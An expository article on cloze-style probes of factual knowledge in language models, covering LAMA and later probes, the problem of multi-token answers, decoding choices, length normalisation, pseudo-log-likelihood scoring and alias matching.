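# Fill-in-the-Blank Tests of Factual Knowledge in Language Models: Answer Length, Answer Choices and Missing Context

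## How a fill-in-the-blank probe tests a model for facts

In a fill-in-the-blank test, or cloze test, the reader supplies a word that has been removed from a sentence. Wilson L. Taylor introduced it in 1953 to measure how readable a text is, and language teachers still use it. Most blanks require vocabulary and grammar, but some, such as "The capital of Uganda is ___," also require knowing a fact. Since 2019, researchers have given sentences like this one to language models, the programs that underlie chatbots, and used the share of right answers as a measure of how many facts a model holds. They call such a test a probe.

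Researchers who use fill-in-the-blank probes hope to measure stored knowledge, meaning facts that a model can produce from its weights (the numbers that training sets) when no text in front of it states them. Some are interested because building a database of facts normally means designing its categories and running software to extract each entry from text, and a model that already held the entries might make much of that work unnecessary. Others want to know whether a fact learned in one language is available in another, or whether an attempt to delete a fact has worked. For all these purposes, researchers have to infer what the weights contain from a score on the blanks.

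### From text to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the name of a city may be one token for one model and three for another. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can read and predict. Google's BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018), while XLM-RoBERTa, a later model for 100 languages, has 250,000 (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

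BERT is a masked language model, trained to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Devlin and colleagues randomly picked 15% of the tokens in each training passage. They replaced 80% of these with a mask marker, swapped some for a random token and left the rest unchanged, then trained the model to predict the originals. The passages came from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. Since this training is itself a fill-in-the-blank test, a researcher can probe BERT without training it further.

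Causal language models, such as GPT, Claude and Llama, predict the next token from the text before it. Text after a blank can't influence their prediction for that blank, so the simplest way to probe a causal model is to put the blank at the end of the sentence.

Both kinds of model finish with the same calculation. For the position to be filled, the network computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and $V$ is the vocabulary,

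$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{u_v}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words that could follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, which keeps the words in the same order. Each probability also depends on which other words are in the vocabulary. If "all" is removed, the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.59, although its logit stays the same. The set of answers the model chooses from is called the output space. It may be a whole vocabulary, a fixed list of candidates, or any string.

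Papers often report the logarithm of a probability instead of the probability itself. A log-probability of 0 means a probability of 1, −0.7 means about one half, and −2.3 means about one tenth.

A language model can learn facts from practice in predicting words because some words are hard to guess without knowing a fact. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, where a model that has learned to predict "Virginia Woolf" has learned who wrote the book. They also give the sentence "The professor said that he", from which a model may learn to connect professors with men. Training does not distinguish the fact in the first sentence from the writers' habit in the second, because in both cases the model adjusts its weights toward whatever word came next.

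### One fact through the LAMA probe

The LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) probe set the pattern for the field. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built it at Facebook AI Research and, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), used it to test six models, including two versions of BERT.

LAMA starts mostly from triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, born-in, Florence). For each relation, the researchers wrote a template by hand, with one slot for the subject and one for the object. The template for born-in is "[S] was born in [O]". Filling in the subject and leaving the object blank gives the cloze prompt "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". The label is the answer that the probe counts as correct, in this case Florence.

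For BERT, the researchers put the mask marker in the blank and read the probabilities at that position. For a causal model, they read its prediction for what follows the last word before the blank.

ELMo, an older model in the comparison, has a vocabulary of about 800,000 tokens, while BERT has about 30,000. A larger vocabulary makes it harder for a model to rank the right token first, so Petroni and colleagues had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models' vocabularies shared. Each label had to be a single token, which excluded multi-token labels (those the tokenizer splits into several tokens).

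For Conti's birthplace, the larger BERT model, BERT-large, ranked Rome first, with a log-probability of −1.8. Florence came second, also at −1.8 after rounding, followed by Naples at −1.9, Milan at −2.4 and Bologna at −2.5. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, Rome and Florence each had a probability of about 0.17 and Naples about 0.15. The main metric, precision at one (P@1), is 1 for a prompt if the label ranks first and 0 otherwise. BERT-large scored 0 here because the label, Florence, ranked second, and it would also have scored 0 if Florence had ranked ten-thousandth. On the prompt "Adolphe Adam died in ___", the same model gave Paris a probability of about 0.6 and the runner-up, London, about 0.03. Paris is correct, so the model scored 1, as it would have with a narrower lead.

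Some relations have several true objects. The prompt "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___" has Uganda as its label, but BERT-large ranked India slightly higher. To avoid counting a true answer as a mistake, the probe removes every other object that its data lists as valid for the same subject and relation before ranking the candidates. If the data lists India for Kenya, India is removed and Uganda moves up to first place. A true answer missing from the data stays in the ranking and can still rank above the label.

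Finally, the researchers averaged P@1 within each relation and then averaged those scores across relations, so a relation with fifty facts counts as much as one with a thousand.

### What LAMA found in 2019

The facts in LAMA came from four sources. Google-RE is a set of facts extracted by hand from Wikipedia, and LAMA uses three of its relations: place of birth, date of birth and place of death. T-REx links triples from Wikidata, a public database, to Wikipedia sentences. LAMA uses 41 of its relations, with at most 1,000 facts for each. ConceptNet holds common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly", and the template is a sentence from the collection with its object blanked out. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers picked 305 that make sense without the passage and rewrote them as statements, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The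 theory of relativity was developed by ___".

| Source | Facts tested | BERT-large, P@1 (%) | Best model outside the BERT family, P@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 32.3 | 18.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 19.2 | 6.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | 17.4 | 4.3 |

The scores behind these averages vary widely. On one-to-one relations in T-REx, such as "capital of", BERT-large scored 74.5%, based on two relations and 937 facts. It scored 34.2% on relations where many subjects share an object, and 24.3% on many-to-many relations. On Google-RE, it correctly completed 16.1% of the birthplaces and 1.4% of the birth dates.

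BERT-large's score of 32.3% on T-REx drew attention in 2019 because it was close to that of software built to extract facts. Petroni and colleagues compared the model with a relation extractor, a program that reads sentences and outputs triples. They gave the extractor sentences known to state the facts in the test, along with generous help in matching names to entities. It scored 33.8% on T-REx and 7.6% on Google-RE, so BERT-large was about level on the first and ahead on the second, without any such sentences to consult. (A baseline that gives each relation's most common answers got 22.0% on T-REx.) On SQuAD, BERT-large scored 17.4%, well below the 37.5% of DrQA, a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia. But BERT-large often ranked the right word near the top without ranking it first, and when a correct answer anywhere in the top ten counted, the gap shrank to 57.1% against 63.5%.

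### Probes since LAMA

*Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) counts 44 datasets that researchers have used to probe models for facts, and describes LAMA as the most prominent for general knowledge. Kalo and Fichtel noted in *KAMEL* (2022) that follow-up studies mostly used only the T-REx part of LAMA, which has 41 relations, so "the LAMA score" in a later paper is often a score on that part alone.

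Most language models are now causal and predict each token only from the text before it, but many test sentences continue after the blank where the object goes. One way around this is to score whole sentences. BEAR, a probe from 2024, fills the blank with each candidate from a fixed list ("Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran") and takes the highest-scoring sentence as the model's answer. For a causal model, a sentence's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a masked model, it is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which is computed by hiding each token in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the true tokens.

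In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested 29 models on BEAR's 7,731 facts. BERT-large got 19.3% right, Qwen3.5-9B 51.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 62.2%. The last two are causal models with more than twenty times as many weights as BERT-large. ModernBERT-large, a recent masked model about the size of BERT-large, got 22.0%, so size probably explains a good part of the difference. BERT-large's 19.3% is not directly comparable with its 32.3% on T-REx, because the facts and the competing answers are both different.

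In 2026, researchers mostly use fill-in-the-blank probes as a measurement within other experiments. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text from which they had removed particular facts. They then tested whether the English knowledge had carried over, using Persian templates that each had one correct and four wrong candidates. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to train models that do not memorise facts, by anonymising the training text. When tested on LAMA, an ordinary Llama-type model with 3 billion weights scored 40.3%, and its counterpart trained on anonymised text scored 3.8%. *PPU-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model that handles images and text has lost selected information about a person. It uses cloze "memory probes" written by GPT-5.4-mini,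 which is instructed to give each blank a single short answer and to avoid vague phrasings such as "known for", which many words could complete.

Multiple-choice questions are the main alternative. *PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) turned Wikidata facts into 18,486 such questions, each with an "I don't know" option, and tested 18 models that had been further trained to follow instructions. Accuracy on the basic wording ranged from 6.58% to 57.59%, compared with 8.64% expected by chance. As with fill-in-the-blank tests, researchers still have to infer which facts a model holds from the answers it chooses.

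### What the score is supposed to mean

Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the hidden object in cloze sentences that express the fact. They described their scores as a lower bound on what the models know, because the results depend on the wording of the templates. For some relations they found other wordings that worked better, and others that worked worse, so a model that failed on the chosen wording might have succeeded with another. They compared this to a conventional database, where a query that uses "is-working-for" returns nothing if the database calls the relation "works-for", even if it contains the fact.

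The definition and the lower-bound claim do not quite fit together. If knowing a fact means completing LAMA's sentence for it, the score cannot be too low. The claim makes sense only if a model knows a fact whenever some reasonable wording brings it out. Later work supports the claim in this looser sense. Safavi and Koutra (2021) report in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* that researchers got higher scores on LAMA's facts by searching automatically for better prompts, but warn that such a search can also tune a prompt to the answers a dataset happens to favour.

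The template argument deals only with missed facts. For the score to be a lower bound, the correct answers must also reflect stored facts. Suppose a model completes 300 of 1,000 prompts correctly, but 100 of those for reasons unrelated to the particular fact. The test then demonstrates only 200 stored facts, and the true total could be anywhere from 200 up. Petroni and colleagues wrote that BERT-large's good results on Google-RE did not mean it got there "for the right reasons", and that it might have learned which names and places tend to occur together.

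Safavi and Koutra write that cloze probing generally assumes that a better score implies more knowledge in the model. They also found that researchers disagree broadly about what that knowledge is, partly because each study sets its own standard for what a model should know. Some of this disagreement is easier to work through if we spell out the six premises that must be true for a correct completion to count as evidence that the model has stored a fact, and for a failed one to count as evidence that it hasn't.

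1. The answer fits the format. A model may hold a fact and have no means of giving it, if the probe accepts only answers of a certain shape. LAMA's restriction to single tokens is a rule of this kind.

2. The score does not favour answers for their length. Once a probe admits answers of several tokens, somebody has to combine several probabilities into one number, and the method of combining them must not push short answers up or long ones down by itself.

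3. Scores from different output spaces can be compared. Coming first among 21,000 tokens is one thing and coming first among five cities is another. A comparison between two models or two studies assumes that the difference lies in the models.

4. The prompt identifies the fact. It has to contain enough contextual hints, meaning anything that narrows down which fact is asked for or what kind of answer is wanted. To complete "Birds have ___", BERT-large chose "wings", and ConceptNet's label is "feathers".

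5. Nothing but the weights supplies the answer. Some experiments add supplied context, a passage placed in the prompt that may or may not contain the answer. If it does, the model can copy.

6. The answer could not be guessed. One T-REx prompt reads "London Jazz Festival is located in ___", and it takes no knowledge of jazz festivals to say London.

The premises affect the score differently when they fail. A format that excludes the correct answer, or a prompt that fits several facts, will mostly make the test underestimate what a model knows, which is consistent with the lower-bound claim. Copying and guessing make the test overestimate it. Answer length and the output space can move a score in either direction. LAMA's standard prompts contain no added passage to copy from, so guessing is the main problem for the lower-bound claim in LAMA's own results, and the argument from templates doesn't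 rule out guessing.

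## Answers of more than one token

LAMA only includes facts whose answer is a single token, so it cannot test whether a model knows that the capital of Argentina is Buenos Aires. Petroni and colleagues adopted this rule because generating a longer answer requires choosing settings, such as how many partial answers to keep while searching and how to adjust a score for length. They expected these settings to obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. They also noted that researchers were still working out how a masked model like BERT should generate several tokens.

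Petroni and colleagues limited their whole probe to single-token answers. They left out two of the five Google-RE relations because most of the objects in those relations were longer than one token, and they took only facts with single-token answers from ConceptNet and SQuAD. They also restricted DrQA, the question-answering system in their comparison, to single-token answers. This meant they didn't have to choose settings for generating longer answers, but it made the sample of facts depend on the tokenizer.

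### Which facts the rule leaves out

*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives the example of Togo, which is a single token, "togo", in the version of BERT that ignores capital letters, but two tokens, "To" and "go", in the version that keeps them. A probe restricted to single-token answers could therefore test only the first version on Togo. Of the names of 194 UN member countries, this restriction would exclude 27% for the first version, 32% for the second, and 88% for RoBERTa, a masked model with a different kind of tokenizer.

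LAMA's answers are single tokens for the models Petroni and colleagues tested, but often not for other models. Wiland and colleagues found that an average of 31.73% of the facts in each relation become unusable for the smaller XLM-RoBERTa model, and 62.86% for the smaller RoBERTa model. RoBERTa loses roughly 90% of the facts about countries' capitals and all of the facts about the instruments musicians play.

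Researchers comparing several models usually keep only the facts whose answers are single tokens for every model. Adding a model to the comparison can therefore remove more facts, and two studies that both report "the LAMA score" may have tested different facts because they compared different models. Researchers could instead test each model on all the facts whose answers are single tokens for that model, but then the models within a study would be tested on different facts.

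The facts that remain are also probably easier than average. Tokenizers tend to keep frequent words whole and split rare ones. As *KAMEL* points out, the answers to LAMA's geographical prompts are therefore often countries or large, well-known cities, while an unrestricted sample would include villages. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better on objects that appear more often in its training text, but they found no such relationship for subjects. So the single-token rule probably raises the average score, even though it can hide facts that a model has stored.

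In specialised fields, the single-token rule leaves few facts to test. *Rewire-then-Probe* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced MedLAMA, a probe with 19,000 prompts about biomedical facts, such as which disease a drug may prevent. Only 2.6% of its answers are single tokens in BERT's vocabulary.

The problem is also severe in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many tokens. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) tested multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages, on a version of LAMA that covers 53 languages. They allowed answers of any length and gave the model the right number of blanks for each one. The model scored 16.94% in Italian and 1.34% in Japanese. On single-token answers alone, it scored 15.27% in Italian and 15.34% in Japanese, so the gap would not have appeared under LAMA's rule.

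Neither comparison gives a reliable estimate of how much the model knows in Japanese. The single-token score covers only 126 facts, compared with 1,675 in Italian, and the overall score may be low because the model lacks the facts or because it can't produce long answers. Across languages, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.81 between the score and the number of tokens in the answers. The score's correlation with the amount of training text was weaker, at 0.43 to 0.51 depending on how they measured the text. Answer length is therefore a plausible cause of much of the difference in scores between languages, though the correlation can't rule out other causes.

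### How a masked model fills several blanks

A causal model can write an answer of any length, one token after another. A masked model needs a set number of blanks first, and it predicts each one separately. In *X-FACTR*, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) developed several ways to get longer answers from masked models. Their probe covers 46 relations in 23 languages, with up to 1,000 facts per relation. Under multilingual BERT's tokenization, 26,781 of the 45,684 English facts have answers of more than one token, as do all but 210 of the 23,142 Chinese facts.

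Their method, or decoder, works as follows.

1. Make several copies of the prompt, the first with one blank, the second with two, and so on up to a limit. The limit was five for English, where more than 90% of names fit into five tokens, and ten for most other languages.

2. Fill the blanks in each copy. The independent method fills them all at once, each with its most probable token. The order-based method goes from left to right and takes the tokens already chosen into account. The confidence-based method also fills one blank at a time, but always picks the blank and token with the highest probability, wherever that blank is.

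3. Optionally, revise the answer. The decoder hides a token it has already chosen and predicts it again, either going from left to right or starting with the least probable token. It stops when nothing changes or it reaches a set number of steps.

4. Compare the copies and keep the answer with the highest total confidence. If $c_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th token in an answer of $m$ tokens, the total is

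$$v(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log c_k$$

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the second step with the prompt "Barack Obama is a ___ by profession" and three blanks. The independent method gives "United of president". Each word might belong in a phrase about Obama, but the model chose each one independently of the words chosen for the other blanks. Filling the blanks from left to right gives "United State President". The confidence-based method starts with "cabinet" in the third blank, then puts "minister" in the first and "of" in the second. The result, "minister of cabinet", is a phrase, but it's the wrong answer.

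The fourth step also has options. One is length normalisation, which divides the total by the number of tokens. Without it, the total might favour short answers, because every extra token adds another negative number. Another option is to recompute the probabilities once the answer is complete. The decoder recorded each $c_k$ when it chose that token, perhaps while the neighbouring blanks were still empty, and the token may be much more probable once they are filled. A third option is beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step instead of only the best one.

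These options can change the answer even when the model's weights stay the same. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in ___", the best single-token answer was "Spanish", but the decoder that did best on English multi-token answers chose "his own words". To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose "Spanish" has a probability of 0.3, whose logarithm is −1.20, and the decoder chose "his", "own" and "words" with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Those three logarithms add up to −2.81, so "Spanish" scores higher. Once all three words are in place, each is easier to predict from the other two, and the recomputed probabilities might be 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Their logarithms add up to −0.84, so "his own words" now scores higher. Length normalisation would have the same effect without any recomputing, because −2.81 divided by three is −0.94, which is also above −1.20.

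### How much the decoder matters

Jiang and colleagues ran these variants on multilingual BERT. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged across relations. The last three rows add options to the confidence-based method with revision.

| Decoder | English, single-token | English, multi-token | Chinese, multi-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 22.40 | 5.57 | 2.22 |
| Left to right | 20.37 | 6.60 | 4.85 |
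| By confidence | 19.53 | 7.38 | 6.41 |
| By confidence, with revision | 19.44 | 7.48 | 6.40 |
| plus length normalisation | 9.43 | 6.18 | 3.93 |
| plus recomputed probabilities | 12.91 | 10.08 | 5.84 |
| plus beam search | 9.29 | 11.06 | 6.30 |

With the independent decoder, the model's accuracy was four times as high on single-token facts as on multi-token ones, but with beam search it was slightly higher on the multi-token facts. All of these scores come from the same weights and facts, so Petroni and colleagues were right to worry about the settings. Their effects also vary between models. For the English-only BERT, switching from independent to confidence-based decoding lowered accuracy from 31.21% to 19.01% on single-token labels and from 5.88% to 3.44% on multi-token labels.

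Some of the gains clearly come from facts that a simpler decoder had missed. For the capital of India, multilingual BERT produced "Rajasthan" with the independent decoder and "New Delhi" with the best one. For the capital of Auvergne, a region of France, the answer changed from "Lyon" to "Clermont-Ferrand", which is correct. A researcher using only the independent decoder would have counted both facts as missing from the model.

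Choosing the number of blanks is a large part of the difficulty. When Jiang and colleagues gave the confidence-based decoder the right number, its accuracy rose by an average of 75% (relative) across languages, though it stayed below 20%. Part of this gain may arise because knowing the number of tokens rules out many wrong answers. In the errors they sampled, the model often repeated part of the subject ("Malin Reuterwall plays with the Reuterwall team") or wrote something that could never be an answer ("Switzerland is named after him"). A decoder limited to entities of the right type might avoid some of these mistakes, but it would also have far fewer possible outputs to choose from.

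The decoders recovered few biomedical facts. *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (2021) used the confidence-based decoder for a probe in which most answers have several tokens. Meng and colleagues tried two versions on MedLAMA with three BERT models, two of them trained on biomedical text, and every score was below 1%. The biomedical models may still have stored more of these facts than they recovered in these tests, because the choice of decoder made a large difference in English.

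The length problem also affects diffusion language models, a newer type that generates text by filling masked positions over several rounds. *DreamOn* (2026) reports that DreamCoder-7B, a diffusion model for programming, filled gaps in code much worse with a fixed number of masks than with the correct number. DreamOn is trained to add and delete masks as it generates text, which made its results stable regardless of how many it started with. *Predict, Don't Iterate* (2026) instead uses a small trained network to estimate the length from the model's internal state before filling begins. Neither paper tests factual knowledge, but anyone probing a diffusion model for facts would face the same problem.

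### Training a model to give longer answers

Another approach is to add a trained part that can produce whole phrases. In *Simple and Effective Multi-Token Completion from Masked Language Models*, Kalinsky, Kushilevitz and colleagues (2023) collected about 93,000 names and noun phrases that appear at least 500 times in Wikipedia and a collection of books. BERT represents only 10.2% of them as single tokens.

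They first checked whether BERT represents such phrases as units. They took sentences containing a phrase like "New York city", hid a different part of the sentence, and recorded how the model filled it in. Then they replaced the phrase and compared the new completions with the originals. The similarity score was 0.76 for a single-token synonym such as "NYC", 0.71 for a related name such as "Chicago" and 0.63 for a random word. This suggests that the model had learned something about what the longer phrases mean, though the difference between a synonym and a related name is small.

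Their more accurate method keeps BERT's existing weights and adds a new set to the last layer, which computes the logits, for each of the 93,000 phrases. The model can then fill a single blank with "New York city" as if it were one token. The researchers trained the new weights on about 45 sentences per phrase. The extended model ranked the missing phrase first in 12.64% of test sentences, compared with 11.6% for T5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights that had learned to fill gaps of any length during its original training. A simpler method, which predicted the number of blanks and then filled one or two with the original BERT, reached 4.3%.

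Most of these sentences weren't tests of facts, so Kalinsky and colleagues had people judge 750 of them. In about half, the missing phrase was part of a specific fact. The extended BERT gave factually correct answers in 32.9% of those cases, and T5-3B in 40.8%.

Wiland and colleagues object that methods like this need further training or another network, which makes them unsuitable for measuring what the original weights contain. The extension for the smaller BERT has 138 million weights, more than the 110 million in the model it extends. If the training sentences mention that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, the new weights for "Kampala" can learn to respond to a blank near "capital" and "Uganda". The fact would then be in the extension, and BERT would supply only a representation of the prompt.

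Kalinsky and colleagues tested the same extension on biomedical key phrases with different underlying models. BioBERT, which had been trained on biomedical abstracts, scored 16.3%, while ordinary BERT scored 12.9%, so the original training affects the score. But a better representation of biomedical text would help the new weights both learn facts and retrieve facts already stored, and this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

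Meng and colleagues make a stronger case for their own method, which does alter the underlying model. They trained the model for less than a minute on 10,000 random sentences from biomedical papers to match the start of each sentence with its end, then used it to rank biomedical entity names as answers. The best model ranked a correct answer first for 5.71% of MedLAMA's prompts and in the top ten for 24.31%. The researchers argue that the facts came from the original weights, and their results support this, since ordinary BERT reached only 1.95% after the same kind of brief training. The improvement over the X-FACTR decoders is harder to interpret, because this method chooses from a list of entities, while the decoders could output any string of tokens.

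The most direct check would be to give the same training to a network with random weights, which has stored no facts, and test it. Kalo and Fichtel mention in *KAMEL* that when other researchers tried this with training data made for LAMA, the random network reached 21%. A trained probe needs such a comparison before its score can count as evidence of stored knowledge.

### Causal models and the KAMEL probe

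Causal models avoid most of these difficulties because they can produce an end marker when the answer is complete. KAMEL uses this ability to test 234 relations with answers of any length. Each prompt starts with up to ten answered questions about other subjects, to show the model how to format its answer, and ends with a new question, such as which languages Natalie Portman speaks. The model separates multiple answers with semicolons and marks the end with a percent sign.

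KAMEL uses the F1 score instead of P@1 because a question can have up to ten correct answers. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the model gave). KAMEL lists five languages for Portman. A model that names three of them and adds Italian, which isn't on the list, has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of about 67%.

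OPT-13b, the best of the five models, scored 17.62% on KAMEL and 52.90% on LAMA's facts, which Kalo and Fichtel tested in the same question format. Both scores include multi-token answers, so the gap can't simply be attributed to longer answers. LAMA's labels averaged 2.87 tokens in these experiments because the models' tokenizer differs from BERT's. KAMEL's labels averaged 4.86 tokens.

Several other differences contribute to the gap of 35 points:

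- **Relations.** KAMEL covers many relations that LAMA doesn't. On the 40 that they share, OPT-13b scored 23.99% on KAMEL, which leaves a gap of 29 points.
- **Literal values.** Some of KAMEL's answers are numbers, such as years of birth, and the models often did about half as well on these as on names. OPT-13b missed birth years by an average of 59 years. LAMA's T-REx facts have no such answers, so this difference probably plays no part in the comparison on shared relations.
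- **Several correct answers.** About 9% of KAMEL's questions have more than one. Scores were much lower on these, partly because the example questions often had only one answer each, and so did not show the model that it should list several.
- **Obscure subjects.** KAMEL samples its facts at random, so many are about little-known people and places. OPT-13b scored 0% on which places share a border, where most of the questions are about municipalities.
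- **Revealing names.** KAMEL leaves out facts whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as the sport played by the Kenya national rugby league team.

The gap on the shared relations is still large, and answer length may explain some of it. The comparison can't show how much, because KAMEL's longer answers also tend to be rarer names, and its questions are about less familiar subjects.

Newer experiments suggest that causal models have the most trouble with the first token of a long answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) questioned 16 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. When a model answered wrongly, they supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

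A correct first token also gives the model a hint. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To test this effect, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token with a wrong one that began an answer of the same type and had about the same probability under the model. Four models continued the correct start more confidently on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore had some knowledge of the right answer beyond the hint, although the hint may account for many of the individual corrections.

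*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found a related pattern across the models' layers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read off which token it would predict if it stopped at any of them. In Llama3-8B, a single-token answer first became the top prediction around layer 20, and the first token of a multi-token answer around layer 25. The later tokens became the top prediction at much earlier layers. The study concludes that multi-token facts are harder to recall, perhaps because the model has to anticipate the rest of the name. Rarity could also explain the delay, since names with several tokens are often rarer.

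### Different strings for the same answer

Anyone building a probe also has to decide which strings count as correct, even when answers are single tokens. In LAMA, BERT-large completed "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs" and scored 0 because the label is "dog". It placed the Australian politician Gordon Scholes in the "Labour" party, but the label is "Labor". Longer answers can be written in more ways, since a country may have a short name, an official name and an abbreviation.

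Many newer probes accept aliases, which are alternative names usually taken from Wikidata. When Kalo and Fichtel counted only the main name of each answer, OPT-13b's score on KAMEL fell from 17.62% to 16.08%. Jiang and colleagues also accepted aliases, but still found that about 3% of the answers they examined were correct but missing from the list, such as "the Federal Republic of Germany" for Germany. These differences are small compared with the effects of the decoder, but they mostly affect longer answers, which can differ from the label in more ways.

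Zhao and colleagues tried a more lenient rule. For each fact, they gave the model a series of prompts, with one blank, two blanks and so on up to the length of the longest answer for that relation. They counted the fact as known if any of the completions contained the label. This credited answers such as "Delhi, India" for Delhi and "the galaxy" for galaxy, and it raised scores noticeably. It also gave the model several attempts at each fact, so some of the increase may have come from the extra attempts rather than the looser matching. They used exact matches for most of their later analysis because partial matches brought in irrelevant tokens.

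Lenient grading needs a limit, because an answer can be true but uninformative. Kalinsky and colleagues give the example of "Europe" as Jules Verne's birthplace, where the missing word was "Nantes". Their judges marked answers that were more general than the original. Without those answers, T5-3B's share of correct facts fell from 40.8% to 30.1%, slightly below the extended BERT's, which fell only from 32.9% to 31.6%.

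Sok and colleagues had another language model grade the answers using the list of aliases. In a sample, 93% of its grades matched labels that the researchers had checked, and most of its mistakes were correct answers that it rejected. A grader like this can accept a correct name that is missing from the list, but its own errors affect the score.

Alternative names can also affect which answer a model gives. Suppose a model gives "America" a probability of 0.25, "the United States" 0.2 and "Canada" 0.3. It will answer "Canada", although the two names for the United States have a combined probability of 0.45. Adding aliases to the answer key would not make that answer correct. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that in a substantial share of wrong answers from models trained to follow instructions, the correct concept had a sizeable probability. The way that probability was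 spread over different wordings distinguished these cases from comparable correct answers.

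## Scoring answers of different lengths

When a probe supplies the candidate answers, as BEAR does, the model only has to rank them, and nobody has to choose how many blanks to use. But the candidates for a capital city might include both Paris and Bandar Seri Begawan. The longer name's score is calculated from several probabilities, while the score for Paris may use only one. Which candidate ranks highest can therefore depend on how the probabilities are combined.

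### Adding or averaging

For a causal model, the chain rule of probability supplies a method. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and with logarithms the product becomes a sum. If $x$ is the prompt and the answer $y$ consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_m$,

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log P(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

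Suppose a one-token answer has a log-probability of −1.5, and the tokens of a three-token answer have log-probabilities of −2.0, −0.3 and −0.1. The longer answer's sum is −2.4, so the shorter answer scores higher. With length normalisation, the longer answer's score is its mean, −0.8, so it scores higher than the shorter one.

The sum is easy to interpret because it corresponds to the probability of the whole answer, which is 0.22 for the short answer and 0.09 for the long one. The mean of −0.8 corresponds to 0.45, which is a typical probability for one token of the long answer, not for a whole answer. Averaging became common because it worked. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Surface Form Competition* as the standard method for multiple-choice tests, and note that earlier work offered little explanation for its success beyond the intuition that sums are biased against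 long answers.

Each extra token adds a negative number to the sum, but splitting an answer into more tokens doesn't have to lower its total. Suppose a different tokenizer had split the short answer into three pieces. The first piece might have a probability of 0.25, the next 0.9 and the last almost 1, because few other words start with the same pieces. The product would still be about 0.22. A long answer can have a low sum simply because the model assigns it a low probability, and a probe should count that against it. The sum is unfair only if the same answer would have scored higher in fewer tokens.

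### Pseudo-log-likelihood and split words

The chain rule doesn't give a score for a masked model, so researchers usually substitute the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). For a sentence $S$ with tokens $s_1$ to $s_n$,

$$\mathrm{PLL}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(s_t \mid S_{\setminus t})$$

where $S_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with only token $t$ hidden.

*A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) showed that this formula inflates the scores of words that the tokenizer splits. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When the formula hides "so", the model still sees "uven" and "ir", and hardly any other piece could come before them. The same happens with the other two pieces. The whole word may be surprising in the sentence, but the model never has to predict it all at once.

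In the made-up example, the first piece of the long answer had a log-probability of −2.0. With the rest of the word visible to the model, that might rise to −0.2, and the middle piece's might rise to −0.1. The total would then rise from −2.4 to −0.4, and the long answer would win even without averaging. X-FACTR's decoder produced the same effect when it recomputed the probabilities of a finished answer.

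Kauf and Ivanova's correction hides the later pieces of a word along with the piece being predicted. The model has to predict "so" without seeing "uven" or "ir", then "uven" with only "so" in view, and then "ir" with both. Written out, the score is

$$\mathrm{PLL}_{\text{l2r}}(S) = \sum_{w} \sum_{t=1}^{|w|} \log P(w_t \mid S \text{ without } w_t, \dots, w_{|w|})$$

where $w$ runs over the words of the sentence and $w_t$ is the $t$-th piece of a word. In the example this restores the −2.0. They also tried hiding every piece of the word at once, including the earlier ones. That turned out to be too harsh, because the model then has to guess "ir" without knowing that the word begins with "souven".

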